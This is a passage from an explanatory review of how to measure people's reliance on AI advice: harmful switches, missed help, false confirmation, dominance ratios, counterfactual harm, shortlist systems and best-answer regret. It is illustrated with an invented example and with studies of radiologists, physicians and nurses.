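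Later experiments suggest that explanations help little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations affect responses to right and wrong advice differently. With explanations, appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as evidence that participants got better at telling the two apart. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues compared plain advice with advice explained by highlighted features, similar examples or both. None of these explanations improved any form of reliance. Explanations with examples were associated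 with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

Other influences mostly trade one measure for the other. In the hotel-review study, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found the opposite pattern with time. When people took longer to decide, they were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice but less likely to accept a needed correction. Longer deliberation went with following the AI less, whatever the quality of its advice. (People may also take longer over particular kinds of case, so the extra time was not necessarily the cause.)

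### Missed help

The 80 refused corrections in the example are cases of *missed help*, in which the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person stayed wrong. They make up 40% of the 200 chances to be corrected, which is 100% minus RAIR. They are not harmful switches, because the person didn't change her answer, but she missed twice as many right answers this way as she lost by following wrong advice.

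One cause is overconfidence. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions with AI advice and asked them to judge their own performance. Those who overestimated themselves relied on the AI less than the others. A tutorial that showed people the correct answers and explained why their own were wrong made their self-assessments more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, but people who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. The researchers suspect that when these people learned they were better than they had thought, they concluded that they were also better than the AI.

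Missed help may also be common among doctors who use language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. Median reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some of the gap may not be missed help, because the physicians wrote their own questions to the model and some may never have got the right answer from it. Goh and colleagues suggest both poor prompting and the dismissal of correct suggestions as explanations, but they tested neither. To count missed help, researchers need to know what the AI told each person about each case, not just how it performs alone.

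### False confirmation

Schemmer and colleagues drop the cases where the person and the AI initially agree, which removes 700 of the 1,000 decisions. This excludes *false confirmations*, in which the AI agrees with a person's wrong answer and gives them a reason to stop looking. These errors matter in medicine. For example, a doctor may miss a tumour on a scan and, when the program also flags nothing, sign the report without asking a colleague.

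In the example, the person and the AI shared 100 errors, and the person stayed wrong in 90 of them. RSR and RAIR would both still be 60% whether there were 10 shared errors or 500.

A comparison group could show whether the AI's confirmation caused harm. Suppose people who answer twice without advice correct 20 of every 100 wrong first answers. The person in the example corrected only 10 of the 100 that the AI had endorsed. The AI's agreement would then have prevented about 10 corrections, which none of the measures so far would count.

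There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in medicine. A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes comes close to providing it. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes *commission errors*, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. The drop of about 32 points looks like omission errors, since readers found those cancers when they worked alone. False confirmation would be among the other 29%, which readers missed even without AI. The AI missed these cancers too,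 but sensitivity doesn't measure whether that made readers more confident or less likely to ask for a second opinion. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only ten readers and the test set deliberately included a high proportion of AI errors.

A rough guide to the risk of false confirmation is the share of initial agreements in which both the person and the AI are wrong. In the example, that is 100 / 700, or one in seven. This share measures how much reassurance their agreement should give, not how the person responded to it. It depends heavily on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, error rates of 30% and 20% would lead to both being wrong in 6% of cases, or 60 in 1,000. Here both are wrong in 100, so the AI's agreement is weaker evidence that the person is right than agreement from an equally accurate colleague whose errors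 were independent.

### The dominance odds ratios

Cabitza and colleagues, who introduced the dominance view, measure the same four kinds of disagreement with odds ratios instead of percentages. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. If 40 cases in 1,000 end with the loss of a right answer to wrong advice, the odds are 40/960. Casolin and colleagues give the formulas, in which N is the number of all cases:

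- Automation bias = [lost / (N − lost)] / [kept / (N − kept)], where "lost" and "kept" count the right first answers that the person gave up or kept against wrong advice
- Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [refused / (N − refused)] / [accepted / (N − accepted)], where "refused" and "accepted" count the corrections that the person turned down or took

For the example:

- Automation bias = (40 / 960) / (60 / 940) = 0.65
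- Detrimental algorithmic aversion = (80 / 920) / (120 / 880) = 0.64

Low values are good on both scales. An automation bias above 1 means people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one more often than they kept their own, which Cabitza and colleagues call negative dominance. An aversion below 1 means people accepted more corrections than they refused, which is positive dominance.

The two ratios contain almost the same information as RSR and RAIR. Automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 50%, and aversion equals 1 when RAIR is 50%. Someone who settles every disagreement with the AI by a coin toss would score about 1 on both, so a score of 1 is not a safe level.

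The percentages are easier to read than the odds ratios, which also change when a researcher adds or removes cases of agreement, because N includes those cases. Without the 700 agreements, automation bias in the example would be 0.62 instead of 0.65, although the person's behaviour would be the same. The ratios also can't be calculated when a denominator is zero, which can happen in small samples.

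Cabitza and colleagues applied their measures to four of their own earlier medical studies. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, negative dominance was greater when the AI's advice came with explanations, which seem to have made people more likely to give in to wrong advice. The evidence on positive dominance was mixed. These results are less favourable to explanations than those of the hotel-review study, where RSR barely changed.

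Resisting advice can also be a problem. In their later work, Campagner and colleagues found a "self-anchoring bias" of 6.94 in decisions about the knee scans, which they say undermined the AI's potential benefit. This is consistent with the radiologists almost never changing their answers.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in medicine did not report a two-step protocol, so it shows how much can be learned from the simpler rates. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12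 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left column gives the acceptance rate for right AI answers, because a radiologist who rates correctly when the AI is right has matched its suggestion. The right column does not directly give the acceptance rate for wrong answers, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong category. Acceptance of wrong answers was therefore at most 80.2% among inexperienced readers, 75.2% among moderately experienced ones and 54.5% among very experienced ones. The reliance slope was at least −0.5, 6.1 and 27.8 points, respectively.

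Readers' experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Trust had a different effect in the hotel-review study, where a better response to right advice came with a worse response to wrong advice. Inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category. Such errors could send healthy women for further tests.

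The 60-point gap in inexperienced readers' accuracy combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it does not show how much wrong suggestions alone cut accuracy. Both columns come from readings with AI suggestions. Right suggestions may have lifted accuracy above what these radiologists could manage alone, and some of the radiologists would have misread the 12 mammograms without any suggestion. To find RSR, the researchers would have needed each radiologist's own rating before seeing the AI's suggestion.

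Sánchez also urges caution because the AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists can be swayed by AI, but it does not show how many cancers a screening programme will miss.

### Physicians given wrong language-model advice

A more recent randomised trial, which Sánchez also reviews, tested language-model advice on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions at will. One group received the suggestions unmodified. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately.

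Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between different mammograms, because the two groups worked on the same cases and differed only in the advice they were offered. But the effect still combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice, as in the mammography study. The comparison group was offered the model's ordinary advice rather than none, so its members may have scored higher partly because the model corrected their mistakes. The result also averages over physicians who consulted the model and any who did not, so the difference between the groups could understate how often people accept a wrong answer once they have read it.

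As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It shows only that wrong AI answers could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of training.

In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. If that holds more widely, a high acceptance of wrong AI answers may reflect how doctors take advice when they are unsure more than any special deference to computers.

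## AI-induced harm: what the person would have decided without the AI

Lee's "AI-harm" measure is the harmful switch rate under another name, and it counts switches even when the AI was right. This looks like an oversight, because Lee's formulas for missed help and for rightly ignoring wrong advice both use the AI's answer. Excluding those switches would cut the count in the invented example from 50 to 40, but the 40 would still not be a count of what the AI caused, because some of those people might have changed their minds anyway. The AI may also have caused some of the ten excluded switches, for instance by giving the right answer with an explanation so confusing that the person rejected it.

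*AI-induced harm* is a wrong decision that the same person, facing the same case, would have got right without the AI. A log of decisions can't show this, because the decision without the AI never happened. The closest substitute is the person's first answer, which they gave without help. It is a good substitute only if they would not have changed it without the AI, and if giving it did not affect how they later used the advice.

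### Second looks and commitment

The two-step protocol gives people a second look at every case. They may catch a slip, reread the question or talk themselves out of a good answer, and some would do this even without advice. To find out how many, researchers need a control group that reviews each case and answers again without seeing any advice.

Suppose such a group answers the 1,000 questions from the invented example and starts with the same 700 right answers. On the second look, its members correct 60 of their 300 wrong answers and change 14 of their 700 right answers to wrong ones.

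| | Two answers, no AI | Two answers, AI shown in between |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 14 | 50 |
| Helpful switches | 60 | 130 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 74.6% | 78.0% |

The AI then accounts for only 3.4 points of the 8-point gain. The same subtraction for harmful switches gives 36, but this is a net figure, not a count of the decisions the AI harmed. If the AI's agreement reassured some people who would otherwise have abandoned a right answer, it must have turned more than 36 other right answers into wrong ones to produce the same total.

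AI can cause harm even when the person doesn't switch answers. If it wrongly confirms a mistake that the person would otherwise have corrected, the before-and-after record shows only that the decision was wrong both before and after the advice.

The size of the harm therefore depends on what "without the AI" means. It could mean one quick answer, an answer after a second look, or an answer after asking a colleague. A clinic where two doctors already read every scan should compare the AI with the second doctor. Researchers who report harm should state which alternative they used.

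Another problem is that giving a first answer may anchor people to it. If so, a two-step study will record fewer switches of both kinds than would occur in a workplace where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) simulate AI-assisted decisions using a related assumption, that people who see the AI's answer first are drawn towards it, while people who work the case out first give the two judgments equal weight. They based this assumption on older research on anchoring and did not test it on AI users.

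Four randomly assigned groups would separate these effects:

- One answer, no AI
- Two answers, no AI
- Two answers, with the AI's answer shown in between
- One answer, with the AI's answer shown from the start

The difference in accuracy between the two groups that answer twice measures the effect of advice on people who have already committed to an answer. The difference between the two groups that answer once measures its effect in a workplace that never asks for a first answer. If advice has a much larger effect when people answer once, commitment is a likely reason, though people who answer twice also have more time to think.

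The groups have to consist of different people because, as Lehner and Yeo point out, a clinician who has found a cancer with the AI's help cannot forget what she saw and read the scan afresh. They make an exception for workplaces that will always ask for a first judgment before showing the AI's. There, the same clinicians can supply the judgments with and without the AI. The study then matches the workplace, which removes the problem of commitment, but some of the switches could still be due to the second look.

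### What randomised groups can reveal

Suppose people are randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Let *p* be the accuracy of the group without AI and *q* the accuracy of the group with it. Because assignment is random, each group shows how the other would have done on average under the same condition, apart from sampling error. But the experiment doesn't show any one person's decision both with and without AI.

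Every decision belongs to one of four types. It would be right with or without the AI, wrong with or without it, harmed (right without, wrong with) or helped (wrong without, right with). The share of harmed decisions, *h*, has to satisfy several conditions:

- *h* cannot exceed *p*, because only a decision that would be right without the AI can be harmed.
- *h* cannot exceed 1 − *q*, because every harmed decision is wrong with the AI.
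- *h* cannot be less than *p* − *q*, because any fall in accuracy has to come from harmed decisions.
- *h* cannot be negative.

Together they give the range:

max(0, *p* − *q*) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)

With *p* = 70% and *q* = 78%, harm could be anything from 0% to 22%. The two accuracies set the same limits on harmful switches, but a study can count those directly from its record of each person's first and final answers. No such record exists for harm, and recruiting more people makes the estimates of *p* and *q* more precise without narrowing the gap between the limits.

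Sorting the cases by whether the AI was right does narrow the range. The researcher only has to run the AI on the unaided group's cases too, without showing anyone the results. Suppose each group answers the 1,000 questions and gets the totals from the example:

| | AI right (800 cases) | AI wrong (200 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 600 | 100 |
| Right with AI | 710 | 70 |
| Least possible harm | 0 | 100 − 70 = 30 |
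| Most possible harm | 800 − 710 = 90 | 100 |

Adding across the columns gives between 30 and 190 harmed decisions, or 3% to 19%. The lower limit is now above zero because people did worse with the AI's help when it was wrong, a loss that the overall gain had hidden. The before-and-after figure of 5% is near the bottom of this range, and a true figure three times as large would fit the trial equally well.

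Researchers can split the cases further by anything that the AI's advice cannot affect, such as the difficulty of the question or the person's experience. If 90% of people get a question right alone and only 40% get it right with the AI, the AI harmed at least half of them on that question, regardless of the results on other questions. But very fine splits can overestimate harm when samples are small. If only ten people in each group answer a question, the aided group will often do worse by chance, and the formula counts each of these drops as harm without subtracting any gains.

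The range narrows to a single number if we assume that right advice never causes a wrong answer and wrong advice never causes a right one. The AI then did no harm in the 800 cases where it was right, and the harm in the other 200 equals the fall in right answers, which is 30 cases, or 3% of the total. The data can contradict this assumption, for example if people do worse with right advice than with none, but cannot confirm it for every individual. The assumption is doubtful in this example, because the AI agreed with the person's first answer in 20 cases where the person then changed it, ten times from right to wrong and ten times from wrong to right. The person might have made all 20 changes just by reconsidering, or the AI might have contributed to some.

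### Accurate and misleading advice for nurses

A drop in accuracy when the AI gives bad advice is some of the best evidence of harm a trial can give. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes an experiment by Mike Rayo, Dane Morey and colleagues, published that June in *npj Digital Medicine*. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used three AI tools to assess ten historical patient cases. They did better with accurate AI recommendations and worse with misleading ones. Adding explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor advice.

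If accuracy on a set of cases falls by some number of percentage points, the AI must have harmed at least that percentage of decisions, by the lower limit derived above. The improvement with accurate advice shows that such advice helped more often than it harmed, though it may still have harmed some decisions.

How much harm this would cause on a ward depends on how often the advice is misleading there. In the invented example, the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and accuracy on those cases falls from 50% to 35%. That 15-point fall implies harm in at least 3% of all decisions. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and people reacted in the same way, the minimum would be 0.75%. An experiment that deliberately includes misleading advice is a good way to measure how people react to it, but the error rate has to come from the hospital.

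Rayo and Morey's group proposes two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical settings. Developers should test people and AI together, and they should use cases that range from strong to weak AI performance. The second requirement is important for measuring harm because a test set on which the AI is nearly always right has few cases where harm could appear. However, the experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is much better evidence about students than about experienced staff.

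### Harm when people must choose from a shortlist

Harm is easier to calculate when people cannot reject the advice. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a person a shortlist of possible answers and require them to choose from it. The aim is to help people without relying on them to judge when to follow the AI. But someone who knows the right answer must get the case wrong if the shortlist leaves it out.

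The system builds the shortlist from a classifier's scores. It always includes the top-scoring answer, plus any other answer that scores at least 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier scores a blurred photograph as 55% dog, 30% cat and 10% bear. With λ = 0.75, the cutoff is 25%, so the person must choose between dog and cat. If the animal is a bear, they will be wrong. At λ = 0 the list contains only the AI's top answer, and at λ = 1 it contains every option, so the person is effectively working alone.

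Straitouri and colleagues take their definition of harm from philosophy, where the "counterfactual comparative account" holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the harm in a single case is:

max(0, answer alone − answer with the system)

The maximum prevents helped decisions from cancelling out harmed ones. In an earlier definition, Jonathan Richens and colleagues take a decision made with the system and compare it with what the person would have decided alone. Straitouri and colleagues do the reverse, comparing a decision made alone with what the person would have decided with the system. The two definitions give the same result when averaged over all cases, but the newer one lets a hospital estimate the harm before exposing any patient to the system.

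The estimate still needs an assumption. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" puts questions about what would have happened in a particular case on the top rung, above questions that an experiment can answer. The paper offers two assumptions, both based on the idea that choosing from a shorter list is easier as long as it contains the right answer.

*Counterfactual monotonicity* means that, in each individual decision, a person who would pick the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it, with everything else held fixed. Someone who is right alone has in effect picked the right answer from the full list, so they would also be right with any shortlist that includes it. They would be wrong if the shortlist omitted it. The harm is therefore exactly the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the shortlist would leave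 out the right answer. A researcher can count these cases from people's unaided answers and the classifier's scores.

*Interventional monotonicity* requires only that people are, on average, at least as likely to be right with the shorter list. An experiment can check this, which is its main advantage, but it gives only a range:

- At least: the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer
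- At most: that share plus the share in which the person is wrong alone and the shortlist includes the right answer

The extra term covers people who would have been right alone but answer wrongly even though the right answer is on the list. There are at most as many of them as there are people who answer wrongly with such a list, and by assumption no more people answer wrongly with it than alone.

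For yes/no questions, a shortlist of one means that the person must accept the AI's answer, and a shortlist of two gives no help. Suppose that the AI in the invented example reports its confidence, and that the system imposes its answer only when the confidence is high enough:

| AI's answer imposed in | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| The 700 most confident cases | 81.0% | 4.0% |
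| The 300 most confident cases | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| No cases | 70.0% | 0.0% |

The inputs for the second and third rows are invented. In the second row, the AI is right in 620 of the 700 imposed cases, the person would have been right in 40 of the other 80, and the person alone gets 190 of the remaining 300 right. In the third row, the AI is right in 290 of the 300 imposed cases, the person would have been right in five of the other ten, and the person alone gets 455 of the remaining 700 right.

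A hospital that wanted the most accurate decisions would choose the second row. One that accepted harm in at most 1% of cases would have to choose the third and give up 6.5 points of accuracy. The upper limit on harm can also be far above the true figure. In the second row, there are 260 cases where the person is wrong when deciding alone and the shortlist includes the right answer, so under the weaker assumption harm could be anywhere from 4% to 30%, although the true figure is 4%.

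To enforce a limit on harm, Straitouri and colleagues adapt a statistical method called conformal risk control. They collect a calibration set of cases that people answered alone and count how many of those decisions each threshold would have harmed. They then choose the smallest λ for which:

(harmed cases + 1) / (all calibration cases + 1) ≤ the limit

The added 1 counts the next case as certain to be harmed by the system. With 499 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, for example, the system may harm at most four of them at the chosen λ. Under the stronger assumption, longer lists never cause more harm, so any larger λ is also acceptable. Under the weaker assumption, the method has to control both parts of the upper limit, and the part for people who are wrong on their own grows as the lists get longer. The method therefore sets a maximum λ as well as a minimum, and sometimes no value satisfies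 both.

The guarantee holds on average over cases and possible calibration sets, so it does not protect any particular patient. A system could stay within the limit overall while harming one group far more often than another. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, and it treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. One dataset held 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another held 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists of the categories. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm. On the noisiest images in the tests, where people alone were right about 77% of the time, the thresholds with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. On easier images there was hardly any trade-off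 between accuracy and harm.

These harm figures are estimates, calculated with the formula for the stronger assumption. The accuracy figures are better supported, because the people who used shortlists showed the same trend as the model's predictions. Except on very easy tasks, they also did better when a list containing the right answer was shorter, which supports the weaker assumption. All the images came from a single benchmark, so it is unknown whether doctors would show the same trade-off.

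### Predicting the effect of a new model from an old trial

A developer may replace a model before a randomised trial of it ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an old trial to set limits on how a new model would perform. The limits apply to the average outcome, such as the share of patients who survive, and not to the share of people harmed. But if the outcome is whether the decision is right, the method gives a range for *q*, the aided accuracy, before anyone has used the new model.

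The method needs the correct answer for every case in the trial and a record of what the new model would have predicted. Its central assumption, "counterfactual correctness", is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one for the same individual. A further assumption is that if people rely more on a model that performs better on a given type of case, its correct predictions should do more good and its incorrect ones more damage. The researchers also assume that outcomes have known minimum and maximum values, which they use wherever the trial offers no useful comparison.

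A simplified version of this reasoning can be applied to the invented example before anyone has seen the AI's advice. Suppose again that right advice never makes a person worse off than no advice, and that wrong advice never makes them better off. People working alone are right in 600 of the 800 cases where the AI would be right, so with its advice they would be right in between 600 and 800. They are right in 100 of the 200 cases where the AI would be wrong, so with its advice they would be right in between 0 and 100. Aided accuracy would then be between 60% and 90%, which includes the 78% in the example. Harm could occur only in the 100 cases where the person alone is right and the AI is wrong, so it could not exceed 10%, the harm rate if the AI's answer were always imposed.

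Zhang and colleagues tested their method with simulated judges, using real data from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before making bail decisions. In the simulation, a model could alert the judge to a high-risk defendant. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1 that was higher if the defendant appeared in court and slightly lower if the judge required bail.

| New alert rule | Data available | Range for the average outcome | True value | Width of range | Width with an earlier method |
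|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk score, lower threshold | Trial of the old rule | 0.430–0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
| New risk score | Trial of the old rule | 0.616–0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| Alerts for scores above 3 | Decisions without AI only | 0.624–0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Alerts for scores above 1 | Decisions without AI only | 0.349–0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |

The ranges always contained the true value and were much narrower than those from the earlier method, which ignored whether individual predictions were correct. They were widest for rules that raised many new alerts. In the first row, the old rule flagged 28.1% of defendants and the new one flagged 80.2%, so the trial contained little evidence about how judges would respond to most of the new rule's alerts. A range from 0.43 to 0.76 would rarely be enough to decide whether to adopt a new rule.

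The simulated judges also responded to alerts much as the method assumes: they became more likely to require bail when an alert came from a more precise model. Real people may react against advice or misread it. The researchers provide tests that can expose such problems. One checks whether outcomes in the old trial were worse when predictions were correct than when they were incorrect. Because these tests compare averages, they can miss correct advice that harms some people but helps a larger number.

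### The cost of harm that people notice

Even a small amount of harm can decide whether an organisation keeps using an AI system. Lehner and Yeo open with the robotaxis that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran in San Francisco. In September 2023, a study on the company's blog found that the taxis had 94% fewer at-fault collisions than comparable human drivers. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the person about 20 feet. A human driver would probably not have done that. California withdrew the taxis' licence, and General Motors later gave up the business.

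Lehner and Yeo explain this kind of decision with a model of a medical facility that uses AI to read cancer scans. All the inputs are invented. The model first gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and multiplies it by how often the outcome occurs:

| Outcome | Utility | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 2 | 14.5% | 16% |
| Cancer missed | −10 | 5.5% | 4% |
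| False alarm | −1 | 18% | 16% |
| Healthy patient cleared | 1 | 62% | 64% |
| Average utility | | 0.18 | 0.40 |

If we count only outcomes, the AI more than doubles the average utility. Lehner and Yeo treat this increase as the benefit to patients, although they chose the utilities from the facility's point of view, with the risk of malpractice suits in mind.

They then add a reward or penalty for decisions that the AI changed, but it applies only if someone notices that the AI was responsible. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, while hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis.

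| Effect of the AI | Share of patients | Chance that someone notices | Utility if noticed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer | 2.5% | 1% | 5 | +0.00125 |
| Caused a missed cancer | 1% | 80% | −30 | −0.24000 |
| Caused a false alarm | 7% | 10% | −2 | −0.01400 |
| Prevented a false alarm | 9% | 1% | 5 | +0.00450 |
| Total | | | | −0.24825 |

The facility's utility with the AI is therefore 0.40 − 0.248 = 0.152, lower than the 0.18 it would have without the AI. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 1% of patients whose cancer the clinician would have found alone. In 1,000 patients, the AI leads clinicians to find 25 extra cancers and miss ten. But people notice eight of the ten misses and, on average, only 0.25 of the 25 extra cancers found.

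The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If the penalty for a noticed miss were 26 instead of 30, the facility would gain slightly from using the AI. The share of harmed patients matters even more, and a randomised trial could not determine its exact value. The accuracies in the model are consistent with the AI causing missed cancers in anywhere from 0% to 4% of patients. With the other inputs unchanged, the facility's utility would be 0.39 at 0% and −0.57 at 4%, although the number of cancers found would be the same.

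Reviewing a case afterwards cannot reliably show what the clinician would have decided without the AI either. Once reviewers know where the tumour is, it looks obvious, and they may wrongly conclude that the clinician would have seen it without the AI. Lehner and Yeo expect this hindsight bias, together with experts' overconfidence, to make people overestimate how often AI causes errors. The penalty in their model is therefore better understood as a penalty for harm that people attribute to the AI, whether or not the AI caused it.

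The comparison is much easier when a new program replaces an old one, because anyone can run the old program and see what it would have recommended. Lehner and Yeo give the example of a new algorithm for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. If it recommends parole for someone who then commits a serious crime, a journalist can discover that the old algorithm would have advised against release. The opposite mistake stays hidden, because a prisoner kept in jail on the new algorithm's advice cannot reoffend. Lehner and Yeo suggest running both algorithms side by side to reveal the old one's mistakes too.

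They also simulated different ways of using AI to read scans, again with invented settings. When clinicians accepted all of the AI's confident readings, patients benefited most in scenarios where the AI and the clinicians disagreed often. The facility lost most in those scenarios, because frequent disagreement led to both more detected and more missed cancers. When clinicians accepted only confident findings of cancer and read every other scan themselves, the facility's penalty almost disappeared. The largest gain in outcomes fell from 0.078 to 0.066, and the facility was better off with the AI than without it.

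## Regret against the better of the human and AI answers

A hospital can eliminate AI-induced harm by switching the AI off, but it then loses every mistake the AI would have corrected. Best-answer regret counts both kinds of loss. It compares the final answers with those of an imaginary chooser who sees the person's first answer and the AI's answer and always picks a right one if there is one. Machine-learning researchers call such a chooser an "oracle", and Lee gives the two formulas under the names "oracle best accuracy" and "regret_best":

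- *Best-answer accuracy* = (first answer right, AI's answer right, or both) / all cases = (600 + 100 + 200) / 1,000 = 90%
- *Best-answer regret* = best-answer accuracy − team accuracy = 90% − 78% = 12%

Lee also describes regret in words, as the proportion of avoidable errors, which gives a different number from the formula. An *avoidable error* is a wrong final answer in a case where the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right. The example has 130 of them (10 + 40 + 80), or 13%. The formula gives 12% because it deducts the 10 cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong but the final answer was right. In those cases the imaginary chooser scores 0 and the real person scores 1, so each one offsets one avoidable error in the total.

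The difference is small here, with 13% avoidable errors and 1% rescues, but it grows when people often reach correct answers that neither they nor the AI had at first. In Cheng and colleagues' study of medical exam questions, that happened in 32 of 939 trials, so regret under the formula would be 3.4 points below the rate of avoidable errors. Regret could even be negative. Reporting avoidable errors and rescues separately prevents this confusion.

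### Where the avoidable errors come from

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person switched to its answer | 40 |
| The person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person stayed wrong | 80 |
| Both were right, and the person abandoned the shared answer | 10 |
| All avoidable errors | 130 |

The 40 and the 10 are the harmful switches, and the 80 are missed help. Avoidable errors are always the sum of these two, because in each one the person either abandoned their own right answer or didn't adopt the AI's.

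The person's other 90 wrong final answers don't count, because neither she nor the AI had the right answer. Lee leaves such cases out to separate failures of collaboration from the limits of the model. Training for this person should probably start with missed help, which accounts for more than 60% of her avoidable errors in the table. A course that taught her to be more suspicious of the AI would address the smaller share of those errors and might lead her to miss more help.

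### Less harm, more regret

Suppose the same person had followed one of two simple policies on the same 1,000 questions.

| Behaviour | Harmful switches | Accuracy | Best-answer regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 70% | 20% |
| The person in the example | 5% | 78% | 12% |
| Always follows the AI | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The two measures rank the behaviours in opposite orders. Someone who never switches suffers no harm from the AI but has the most regret, because she turns down all 200 corrections. Someone who always follows the AI accepts all 200 but loses 100 right answers of her own. If a paper reports only one measure, its choice of measure determines which behaviour looks best.

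The choice depends on how much worse it is to spoil a right answer than to leave a wrong one uncorrected. If a harmful switch counts as much as *w* other errors, the weighted error total is 300 for never switching, 50*w* + 170 for the person's actual behaviour, and 100*w* + 100 for always following the AI. Always following the AI has the lowest total if *w* is below 1.4, and never switching has the lowest if *w* is above 2.6. Between those values, the person in the example does better than either policy, although her results look mediocre in both columns.

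Regret and accuracy, by contrast, rank the three behaviours identically, because best-answer accuracy depends only on the first answers and the AI's answers, which are the same in every row. When two groups see the same cases with the same AI and start out equally accurate on each case, comparing their regret adds nothing to comparing their accuracy. Regret provides separate information only when the AI, the people or the questions change. A rise in regret can then mean either that people used the advice worse or just that there was more good advice to miss.

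### The better single source and complementary performance

Choosing the right source case by case is much harder than beating one source overall. The better single source in the example is the AI, with 80%, and the team is 2 points below it. The best-answer standard is 10 points higher, which corresponds exactly to the 100 cases where only the person was right. Those 10 points are the most that anyone could gain over the AI by choosing between the two answers. The share of this gain that a team captures is:

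(team − better single source) / (best-answer accuracy − better single source) = (78% − 80%) / (90% − 80%) = −20%

The share is negative here. It is above zero only when a team achieves complementary performance by beating both the person and the AI.

Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the case-by-case standard is never easier to meet than the overall one. They are equally hard to meet only if one source does at least as well as the other on every case. Ferrario considers both legitimate. The overall comparison may be enough for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, where the alternative is to use one model throughout. He prefers the case-by-case comparison for medical diagnosis, court decisions and other work where individual errors matter, because a good average can hide them. That is a good reason to study the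 errors, but high stakes don't make it easier to know at the time which answer is right.

Ferrario also proves that a team which always ends up with one of the two original answers can never beat the case-by-case standard, because its final answer can be right only if the person's or the AI's was. He uses this standard to define complementarity and concludes that reliance can never achieve it. Someone who picked the right source every time would have a regret of zero and would beat the AI by 10 points in the example. She would not have achieved complementarity by Ferrario's definition, though she would have by most other papers' definitions.

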